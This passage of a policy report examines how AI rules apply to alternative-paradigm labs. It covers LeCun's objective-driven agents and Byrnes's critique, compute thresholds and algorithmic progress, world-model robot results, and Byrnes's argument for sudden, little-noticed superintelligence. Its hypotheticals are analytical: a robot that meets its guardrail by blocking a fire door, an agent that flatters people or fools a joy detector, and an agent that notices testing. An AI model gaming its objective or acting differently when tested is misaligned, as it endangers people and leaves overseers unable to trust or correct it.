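IC, the "intrinsic cost", contains the agent's basic drives, which its designers fix in advance. TC, the "trainable critic", learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, carries out the first step and then plans again. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to stay fixed so that the agent's behaviour could not drift as it learned.

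Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a box, and its designers set a penalty of 1 for each second and 1,000 for hitting a person. The short route takes 40 seconds and has a 10% chance of a collision, so its expected penalty is 40 + 100, or 140. A longer route takes 60 seconds with no chance of a collision, so its penalty is 60. The robot takes the longer route without needing separate training to be careful on the short one.

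In later talks, LeCun has called this approach "objective-driven AI" and described the built-in constraints as guardrails. He contrasts it with LLMs, which learn during training to avoid harmful answers but can still give them when a user asks in an unusual way. An objective-driven agent checks every plan against its guardrails before acting, so a clever request should not get around them.

Engineers can read the fixed costs and change one without retraining the whole system. This is an advantage over LLMs, whose values nobody can adjust so directly. If the robot risks collisions too readily, for example, engineers can raise the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 and immediately see which route it chooses.

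### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in a 2023 essay that LeCun's plan "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". He thinks the design might lead to powerful AI, but objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. An agent that reliably minimizes its costs is only as safe as those costs, and he thinks the drives LeCun sketches could produce a powerful agent with no real concern for people.

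For example, suppose the warehouse robot finds a third plan, which is to shut a fire door so that nobody can enter the short aisle. This takes 45 seconds and removes any chance of a collision, so it scores 45, which is better than both other plans. The robot would block an emergency exit while fully obeying its guardrail. Its designers can add a penalty for blocking doors only if they think of it, and a more capable agent would find more plans that they had not considered.

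Broader drives are even harder to write down. LeCun suggests that an agent's cost could fall when it perceives joy in nearby people, to motivate empathy. The agent would need a way to recognize joy, which would probably have to come from training. It could then lower its cost by helping people, by flattering them, or by learning which expressions its detector misclassifies as joy. The cost would be fixed, but it would depend on a detector that could be wrong. The trainable critic might also be inaccurate in situations unlike those it was trained on.

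LeCun's comment on the summer's incidents has the same problem. If the agents did exactly what people had asked, the people had left something important out of the request. He is right that the labs should have built a better sandbox, which would have contained the damage. But a warehouse robot or a company's purchasing agent has to act outside a sandbox to be useful.

His usual answer to such worries is that engineers make technology safe by improving it over time. Decades of testing and redesign made jet engines reliable, though nobody had proved in advance that they could be. On this view, developers would start with weak agents, see where their objectives fail and correct them before building stronger ones. That is a good answer for a warehouse robot, whose mistakes are visible and mostly local, but it is less reassuring for an agent that can notice when people are testing it. Byrnes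 also thinks progress could be too sudden for gradual correction.

Both men could be right about different products. A robot arm in a fenced-off factory cell needs only a few constraints, and engineers can state most of them in terms of speed, force and distance. An agent that runs a company or does scientific research would need constraints on things like deception and abuse of power, for which nobody has a good formula. AMI has shown early interest in manufacturing, which is closer to the robot arm, but it also wants to build highly capable general models, which would be closer to the agent.

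Even perfect guardrails would not prevent misuse, because a person with a copy of the software can alter the intrinsic cost even though the agent can't. Someone who stole Case 3 could delete the penalty for hurting people and keep all its skill at planning. LeCun has long argued for releasing AI models openly, and openly releasing a system of this kind would give everyone that option.

AMI could still turn LeCun's claim into a promise that outsiders can check. It could publish the fixed cost functions for each product, describe how the system recognizes the things it must avoid, and pay people to look for plans that satisfy every guardrail and still do harm. This framework would suit AMI's technology better than a copy of OpenAI's, and it would test the part of the design that LeCun and Byrnes disagree about.

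## Does training compute still indicate danger when the method changes?

Training compute is still a fairly good way to identify the most capable conventional language models, but it is a poor guide to the danger of a system that learns in a new way. The link between compute and capability was measured on one family of models and might not hold for others. Even within that family, the link weakens as methods improve, and researchers' estimates of that improvement range from threefold to 60-fold a year. This matters because compute thresholds are the only part of the rules that applies automatically, while everything else, from EU designation to voluntary promises, depends on somebody deciding to act.

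### Why compute works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that more compute lowers a model's prediction error, and that lower error tends to bring more abilities. A more able model can do more harm because people can misuse it for more things and more people come to depend on it. They accept that this indirect link makes compute only a rough proxy for risk.

Heim and Koessler also consider whether regulators could use estimates of risk, tests of capability, or "effective compute", which adjusts the FLOP count for improvements in method. Each would track danger more closely than raw training compute, but is much harder to measure early enough to serve as a first filter. They would give other measures more weight if scaling laws stopped holding.

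A government could also set different thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those using biological sequence data, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a language model developer. Evo 2, the DNA model, would have exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of about 22. Officials could set a separate threshold for world models or simulator agents, but they would need to know roughly how much compute makes such a system dangerous, and nobody has that data yet.

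### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then the head of Cohere's research lab, argued in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Cohere's primer summarizes her evidence. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats in images. A year later, researchers did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Among language models, Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

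Part of that last contrast comes from counting parameters instead of compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's makers used 3.5 trillion. By the six-operations rule, Llama used 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker's point still holds, because Llama was the better model with about a fifth of the compute, but the gap is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

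She also argues that capability alone doesn't determine risk, which also depends on a model's training data, its safety training and how people use it. The primer contrasts compute thresholds with the birth-weight thresholds doctors use, where the link between the measurement and the harm is direct and well studied. It also warns that developers might try to stay under a compute threshold instead of making their models safer.

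Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They have a point, because a first filter only has to catch the most dangerous models, even if it ranks models incorrectly. Most of Hooker's examples are of small models overtaking older, larger ones, and a threshold can still work in those cases as long as today's most capable models are large. Her remarks about new designs are harder to answer. She notes that the transformer, and before it networks specialized for images, brought advances that did not always depend on more compute.

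### A scaling law describes one family of models

Researchers fit a scaling law to the results of many training runs. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version, where C is training compute in FLOP:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

A loss of 1.7 would remain however much compute was used, because text is partly unpredictable. The loss above 1.7 shrinks by about 30% each time compute grows tenfold. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP would have a loss of about 1.99, one with 10^25 about 1.84, and one with 10^26 about 1.80.

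All three constants come from transformers trained on text, and there is no reason to expect the same ones elsewhere. To measure the effect of changing only the architecture, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers and small LSTMs and compared how fast each improved with compute. An LSTM is an older kind of network that carries a running memory from one token to the next. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers extrapolated the curves to a typical 2023 compute budget, the gap between an LSTM and an early transformer was 352-fold.

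Suppose a 2016 law had covered language models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP because LSTMs of that size had begun to look risky. If the extrapolation is right, a transformer could have matched such an LSTM with about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and the law would have missed it. The officials' measurements would have been accurate for LSTMs but would not have applied to transformers.

Training compute indicates even less about a system's abilities when the data or training method changes. The curve for text doesn't help us assess Case 1, the world model, just as perplexity on text didn't. For Case 3, the simulator agent, the compute total includes what the agent used trying things that didn't work. Its total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is still useful evidence that somebody put a lot of resources into it, but we can't use the text curve to estimate its abilities from that number.

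### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. If it improves by a factor g every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from C₀ to C₁ in

years = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(g)

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reproduce that ability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could reproduce it with 10^25 FLOP after log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and compute totals.

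| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for compute to halve | To 10^25 FLOP | To 10^23 FLOP | To Case 2's 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.8 years |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

As training becomes more efficient, the leading developers still stay above compute thresholds because they keep using more compute. Training compute for frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures. Developers following behind them can escape the thresholds, because they reach last year's level of capability with a fraction of the compute it took then.

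When officials discover a dangerous ability in a 10^26 FLOP model, they know that smaller developers will have it later, and they can use the delay to prepare. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, they have about two years before it takes a tenth as much. If it falls 60-fold a year, they have less than seven months, which isn't long enough for California to amend a definition.

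Regulators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to about 3 × 10^22 after two years to cover the same capability. It would then also cover Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter phone model and many other harmless models. If the compute needed fell only threefold a year, it would have to drop to about 10^25, which is already the EU's threshold.

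### Why the estimates differ so much

The lower figure comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error fell about threefold each year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Their study covered only pre-training.

The higher figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses scores on an index of ten benchmarks instead of prediction error. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes was a nearly 60-fold drop in the compute needed each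 year, and the median was 16-fold.

The estimates behind those two numbers vary widely. At one score level, the compute needed fell only about twofold a year, and at another about 30,000-fold. The researcher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. As a check, the researcher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

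A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had made later ones look efficient. When the researcher removed both, the weighted average estimate of yearly progress fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, because newer developers tune their models to the benchmarks and reasoning models use more compute when they answer. But the commenter's own forecast for the following year implied progress of about 13-fold, close to the researcher's median.

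Much of the gap between 3 and 60 therefore comes from what each study counts. The benchmark scores reflect everything developers do after pre-training, as well as the benefit of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, according to an essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers.

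*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of three- to fourfold progress a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch's concerns training, and another is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. For the third, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the falling price of running models in *The Price of Progress*, and got threefold by looking only at open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

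The broader measure is more relevant for a regulator worried about followers, since a follower will use every method available. The figures vary so widely that I would not put much weight on 60 rather than 16 or 20. Distillation requires a large model to imitate, which would itself have crossed the threshold, but a startup that got its efficiency from a new method would not need one.

### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

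The rate may also be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses figures that OpenAI published in November for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

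Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute would reduce error by less each year, so for progress to accelerate, OpenAI must have increased compute unusually fast, found better methods or data, or both. The losses alone don't show which happened. Compute thresholds detect larger training runs, but they can miss a smaller run that achieves the same result with a better method.

The steep line may simply show OpenAI catching up, in which case it won't continue at that slope. gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pre-training for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but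 possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

Broader measures of ability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that on 5 December METR researchers hypothesised that the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

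More jumps might follow, even if this one wasn't part of a trend. Lorica notes that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help bring a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027. If that happens, last decade's threefold rate will be little help in predicting how long a threshold will last.

### Does finding a better method take a lot of compute?

Most of the evidence suggests that inventing a more efficient training method takes little compute. If so, a compute threshold is less robust than it would be if only companies with enormous computers could invent such methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute behind the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Researchers limited to the compute used to train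 GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could have developed about half of the innovations, and a quarter needed almost no compute.

The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a single A100 chip could do in a day and a half at full rated speed. A discovery on that scale would not reach any compute threshold in force.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea holds up in large models, so the actual compute used was higher. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which would be expensive for a university but not for a startup with a billion dollars.

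Finding an innovation is different from benefiting from it. Besides comparing LSTMs with transformers, Gundlach and colleagues removed newer components from a small transformer one at a time to measure how much compute each saved. Most saved less than half. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, though multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7. Including estimates from other studies for data, tokenizers and similar improvements, the total gain was about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

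The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scales. Extending the measured curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments used models with no more than 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to small errors in the slope for LSTMs.

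Patel and Han (2026) also found modest gains at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, pairing the public recipe of one year with the public data of another, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything, and that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible.

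These findings make it less likely that ordinary progress will make a tiny model dangerous, but "tiny" here means the scale of a laboratory experiment. Case 2's 6 × 10^22 FLOP is more than four times the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues expect the large gains to appear, so their work gives little reason to think a model of that size will stay weak.

It also changes how to read the erosion table. If most progress came from two changes, a smooth yearly rate averages rare jumps with long periods of little progress, and alternative-paradigm labs are trying to produce the next jump. That jump might be hard to recognize, because a design whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small tests. A lab with such a design would need a large training run to prove its advantage, and that run could exceed a compute threshold. The transformer followed this path. GPT-3 came three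 years after the original paper and used about 8,000 times as much compute as all the paper's experiments.

### Could small budgets catch up anyway?

*Meek Models* argues that developers with little money will eventually come close to the leaders even without a breakthrough. It compares a developer who spends $1,000 on each model with a leader who starts from the same budget and spends about 3.6 times more every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). With the scaling law given earlier, and 10^17 FLOP per dollar at the start, the difference in their losses after t years is:

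gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14.0^(−0.155t))

The gap widens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 by year ten, although the leader is then spending over 300,000 times as much as the small developer. The leader has run into diminishing returns, while the small developer still gains a lot from each shared improvement.

If this model were right, compute would gradually stop separating dangerous AI systems from the rest. But it assumes that better algorithms help large and small developers equally, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, with the same lead author, suggests that they help developers with large budgets more. It also assumes that small developers learn the leaders' methods, which companies increasingly keep secret. The data are mixed. AI systems that are cheap to run have closed much of the gap with the best ones on a standard knowledge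 test, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared systems by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

The argument in *Meek Models* is weakest for labs pursuing other approaches. It concerns models that imitate a fixed body of human text, from which they can learn only a limited amount more. *Meek Models* leaves open whether the result holds for systems that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, since these can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain.

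### The reasoning-model precedent

Governments have already seen one change in how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. Until 2024, developers improved language models mostly through larger pre-training runs. For o1, previewed on 12 September 2024, OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out long chains of reasoning before replying.

Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch thinks o1's extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

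DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far less computing power than OpenAI, published its methods, so the same effect is easier to see in its work. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Reasoning models also shift some of the compute from training to use. By the two-operations rule, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 10^14 FLOP on a 500-token reply. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 40 times as much, and none of this compute counts towards a training threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that can reason at length or try many times.

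Competitors followed quickly. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*. In January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1, presumably at a fraction of the development cost, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning gives about 4 × 10^24 for a model like R1, which is 40% of the EU's threshold and 4% of the American states'. OpenAI hasn't published figures, but outside estimates put GPT-4 at around 2 × 10^25, and o1 was probably in the same range or somewhat above. The EU's threshold would therefore have covered o1 but not the later R1, and the states' threshold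 of 10^26 might well have missed both.

The leading labs didn't stay below 10^26 operations for long, because they put more compute into reinforcement learning once it worked. Epoch found that the compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, and expected it could soon make up most of the total. A rule that counts reinforcement learning, as California's does, would include that growth. Epoch concludes that compute is still useful for choosing which models to examine, because the strongest ones will probably still come from the labs that use the most. But it also finds that compute is getting worse at predicting what those models can do.

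This is decent evidence that a compute filter can still work when the method changes, at least for the leading companies. It is less reassuring about labs pursuing other approaches. Reasoning training worked because OpenAI and DeepSeek applied it to large language models that already knew a great deal, so the total still included much of the old compute. An agent that learns from experience alone does not start from such a model, so its total would not include that compute. DeepSeek also used an approach that OpenAI had shown to work months earlier with a larger model. If a startup were the first to find a powerful method, and the method needed little compute, people would have no advance warning from a larger model.

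## How close are these labs to dangerous capability, and could they get there suddenly?

No alternative-paradigm lab has publicly shown a system with much skill at the things AI safety rules are meant to prevent, such as hacking or weapons development. The best systems built on Yann LeCun's ideas can plan a robot arm's next few movements, and the unconventional language models are well behind the leading ones. But several of the labs could afford to train a model above every compute threshold now in force. Steven Byrnes, the researcher who criticized LeCun's safety plan, argues that a better method might attract little notice until shortly before it became extremely powerful. Results from today's world models are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out, because his argument is about a method that nobody has found yet.

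### Robots that plan with a world model

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that by mid-November 2026 AMI Labs had announced no product, model or benchmark result, and that its leaders don't expect to have anything to sell for about five years. But LeCun and his collaborators have published a lot of research on AMI's approach, much of it at Meta. AMI Labs (2025) cited some of this research in its pitch to investors as evidence that world models work.

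The best-known example is V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). It uses the joint-embedding design, so it predicts a compressed summary of a scene rather than a picture of it. Its encoder has about a billion parameters and learned by filling in missing patches in more than a million hours of internet video. The team then trained a smaller network on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm to predict how the arm's movements would change the scene.

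To reach the result shown in a photo, the system simulates 800 possible movements and refines the best ones ten times. The arm then makes the first move, and the process repeats.

The team tried this in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The arm always reached its target position. It gripped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, but it needed extra photos of the steps in between. A rival model that imitates human demonstrations moved the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. These percentages are rough because each task had only 20 trials.

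Planning each movement took 16 seconds, and moving a cup took 18 movements, so the planning alone took nearly five minutes for a task a person does in a few seconds. The researchers also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

V-JEPA 2 took little compute to train by the standards of AI regulation. Assran and colleagues estimate that training the encoder at full resolution throughout would have taken about 60 years on one A100 chip, and that increasing the resolution gradually cut this by a factor of 8.4. That leaves about seven years on one chip, or at most 7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than the EU's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models.

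Progress since then has been quick. A planner like this tends to fail when a task requires steps that don't make the scene look more like the goal, such as lowering the gripper to fetch a cup before moving it. French Tech Journal (2026) describes a planner from April that works at more than one timescale. Given only a single photo of the goal, it raised the success rate for moving objects from 0 to 70%.

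In November, *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reported another improvement, using V-JEPA 2's encoder with a new predictor and a different robot arm. After training on some practice data from that arm, the system completed 85 of 100 simple tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, when given a photo of the goal. It completed 94 when given a typed instruction instead. Each plan took 1.2 seconds on a gaming graphics card. Typed instructions would make such a system easier to test than Case 1, the world model that takes no text. The system would still fail the EU's output test, because it produces only movements.

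*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AMI researchers, stacks several world models. The top one plans far ahead in little detail, and each level passes a subgoal to the one below. In a simulated maze, the upper levels keep track of a four-legged robot's location but lose the exact position of its legs. Using three levels raised success in the maze from 18% to 73%. Adding a fourth lowered it to 63%, and on a block-pushing task even the third lowered performance, probably because the training recordings were too short. All the tests were in simulation except for an offline comparison using recordings of real robots.

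The largest model of this kind comes from Meta and the Quebec institute Mila. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes predictors with up to 8 billion parameters, the same size as Case 1, trained on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Only models trained with more than 10^22 FLOP could solve simulated tasks that involved handling objects. On a real arm, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying. *AMI + JEPA* (French Tech Journal, 2026) attributes this work to AMI, which *RoboJEPA*'s list of institutions doesn't support. The article also reports that Mahmoud Assran, a leader of both this project and V-JEPA 2, has joined AMI.

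These arms are a long way from the kind of manual skill that would worry a regulator, such as making a pathogen without human help. If failures are independent, an arm that completes each step 94% of the time would finish a 50-step laboratory procedure in less than 5% of attempts. The same calculation predicts 78% for a chain of four steps, and the arm in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* completed 11 of 15 such chains, or 73%. Real laboratory steps are also much harder than pressing a button. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that work from LeCun's own circle showed current models were still brittle.

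World Labs says Atlas can generate up to a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path that the user draws, and that it often needs only two or three photos to reconstruct a real place in 3D. The obvious misuse is convincing fake video, which other companies' video generators already make possible. Atlas can also turn footage of real places into simulations for training robots, so its largest contribution to danger might come through an agent that somebody else trains in those simulations.

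### Unusual language models and tiny puzzle solvers

Inception's Mercury models stand out mainly for their speed. The company reported in 2025 that its smallest coding model generated more than 1,100 tokens a second on a single H100, several times faster than conventional models of similar quality. But Inception compares its models with the leading labs' small, fast models, not their best ones. A fast model could help an attacker by making many attempts cheaply, but only if it can sometimes succeed at the task.

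Liquid AI's models for phones are much weaker. Its LFM2 model with 1.2 billion parameters scored about 31% on a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing gives 25%. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the hardest part of the same set in 2024. LFM2 used slightly more training compute than Case 2, so it shows how far a real model trained with about that much compute is from matching the world's best.

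The tiny puzzle solvers looked less like a breakthrough after independent testing. Sapient reported that its hierarchical reasoning model (HRM) scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. That beat some large language models. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the test, then tried HRM on hidden puzzles. The model scored 32%, still impressive for its size, but only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

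ARC Prize also tested which parts of HRM accounted for its score. Replacing the two-level design that gave HRM its name with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only a few points. A simpler technique, in which the model repeatedly revises its own answer, helped most. HRM had also trained on the example grids from the puzzles it was tested on. When the testers removed all other puzzles from its training, its score on the public set fell only from 41% to 31%, so it had learned mostly about those particular puzzles and not a general way of solving them.

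The Samsung model, the tiny recursive model (TRM), keeps the revision trick but drops most of the rest of HRM's design. It did somewhat better than HRM with a quarter of the parameters, and cost a few hundred dollars to train. But it scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% in December 2025. Neither puzzle solver can write code, hold a conversation or do anything on the list of hazards.

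### The distance from the leading models

METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take people, give a rough idea of the gap. The best language models now have horizons well above five hours, while the robots' tasks would take a person a few seconds (moving a cup) or perhaps half a minute (following four simple instructions). The comparison is unfair to robots because METR's tasks are mostly software, but software is also where the danger is best documented. None of the alternative systems with published results has shown hacking ability close to that of OpenAI's Astra.

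LLM-based systems also compete with the world-model startups on physical tasks. FutureSearch reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a set of questions about how robots should act, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robot-control test. FutureSearch gives AMI a 15% chance of publicly beating a leading LLM-based system on any widely recognized test before 2028. It also forecasts that AMI will release its first public product, model or programming interface around March 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to June 2030.

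The labs that publish their results have shown systems far from dangerous capability, and most of their work isn't aimed at hacking or biology. But a lab could have a stronger system it hasn't disclosed, especially a company as closed as Safe Superintelligence.

### What $300 million buys

These labs have small models today, but not because they lack money for larger ones. The compute a budget can buy is:

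training compute = (budget / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × operations per second

A lab that spent $300 million renting H100 chips at $2 an hour would get 150 million chip-hours. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its rated speed, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the American states' threshold.

Two dollars was a fairly typical price in 2025. Prices have moved up and down since, and they vary with the supplier and the length of the contract. The table shows how much the answer changes if chips cost more.

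| Spending on one model | $2 per hour | $3 per hour | $4 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 2.2 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| $100 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $300 million | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| $1.03 billion (all that AMI raised in March 2026) | 7.4 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^26 |

At any of these prices, $30 million is enough to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold and $300 million to pass 10^26. AMI could reach 10^26 with about 13% of its March funding at the lowest price and 27% at the highest.

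In practice, $300 million would probably buy less compute. Sustaining 40% of rated speed takes well-tuned software, which exists for transformers but may not for a new design, and an agent's chips may sit idle while they wait for a simulator. At half the speed and $4 an hour, $300 million buys only 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab also spends much of its compute on experiments. If a quarter of the $300 million went into the final model at the original price and speed, that model would also get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below the states'.

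Finding the chips could be harder than paying for them. A lab would need about 34,000 H100s to use 150 million chip-hours in six months. Magic, a coding startup, has 8,000 and would need more than two years.

So a well-funded startup can cross the thresholds, and it would have good reason to if its method improved with scale. World Labs expects this of Atlas. For LeCun's approach, Zholus and colleagues fitted this curve, where C is training compute:

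error = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

A, α and γ are constants, and E is the error that would remain no matter how much compute was used. The curve predicted the quality of models larger than those used to fit it, and models with lower error were also better at planning. A lab with a curve like this can roughly predict what a larger model will do before paying to train it. This makes it less risky to invest in the large training runs that the compute thresholds were designed to catch.

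The same calculation is much more worrying for a method that doesn't need scale. At $2 an hour, the 10^22 FLOP that separated the more capable RoboJEPA models from the rest costs about $14,000.

### Byrnes's argument

In two essays in 2025, Byrnes argued that the most dangerous AI will probably come from a small group working on a new method, with little warning. He has in mind "brain-like" AI, which would learn according to the same principles as the human brain. The argument depends on five premises:

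1. Language models will never be able to do things like found and run a billion-dollar company without human help.
2. The human brain shows that a much better learning method exists, and the method is simple enough for people to discover.
3. The method will need very little compute.
4. It will look unimpressive until it is close to human ability.
5. Getting from there to far beyond human ability will take little extra work.

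He argues that the brain's design is fairly simple, because it has to fit into about 25,000 genes that also specify the rest of the body. The same design, unmodified, let people invent farming and build rockets. Most of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to repeat the same structure, and he thinks it runs roughly one learning algorithm throughout.

His compute estimate is extremely low. He guesses that a human-level system could be trained from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that leading language models used in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of Case 2's total. Renting that much compute would cost about $28,000 at the price and speed used above.

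He expects little warning because a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, and until it had done so it would be worse than products people already have. Language models, by contrast, get a great deal of knowledge early on by imitating human text. He compares brain-like systems to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games from nothing. It took a lot of work to build a program that could reach the level of a good human player that way, but little more to go far beyond it.

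Once a system had got that far, developers could make it larger and faster and run many copies. Byrnes estimates that the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years, and that the approach would go from obscurity to superintelligence in no more than about two years. The system might never reach customers, since its developers would still be experimenting with it. He thinks that tens of thousands of groups could then train their own, and that knowing where the large data centers are would help only slightly. Capability tests would also be less reliable, because the system could keep learning after testing.

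In 2025, he estimated that the new method was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he says he could be wrong.

### Where evidence bears on the argument

The first premise is about what language models will never do, so no result today could prove it. The tasks these models can finish alone have become much longer since 2025, which counts against it. If the premise is false, the rest of the argument could still be true, but dangerous capability would probably come first from companies that regulators already watch.

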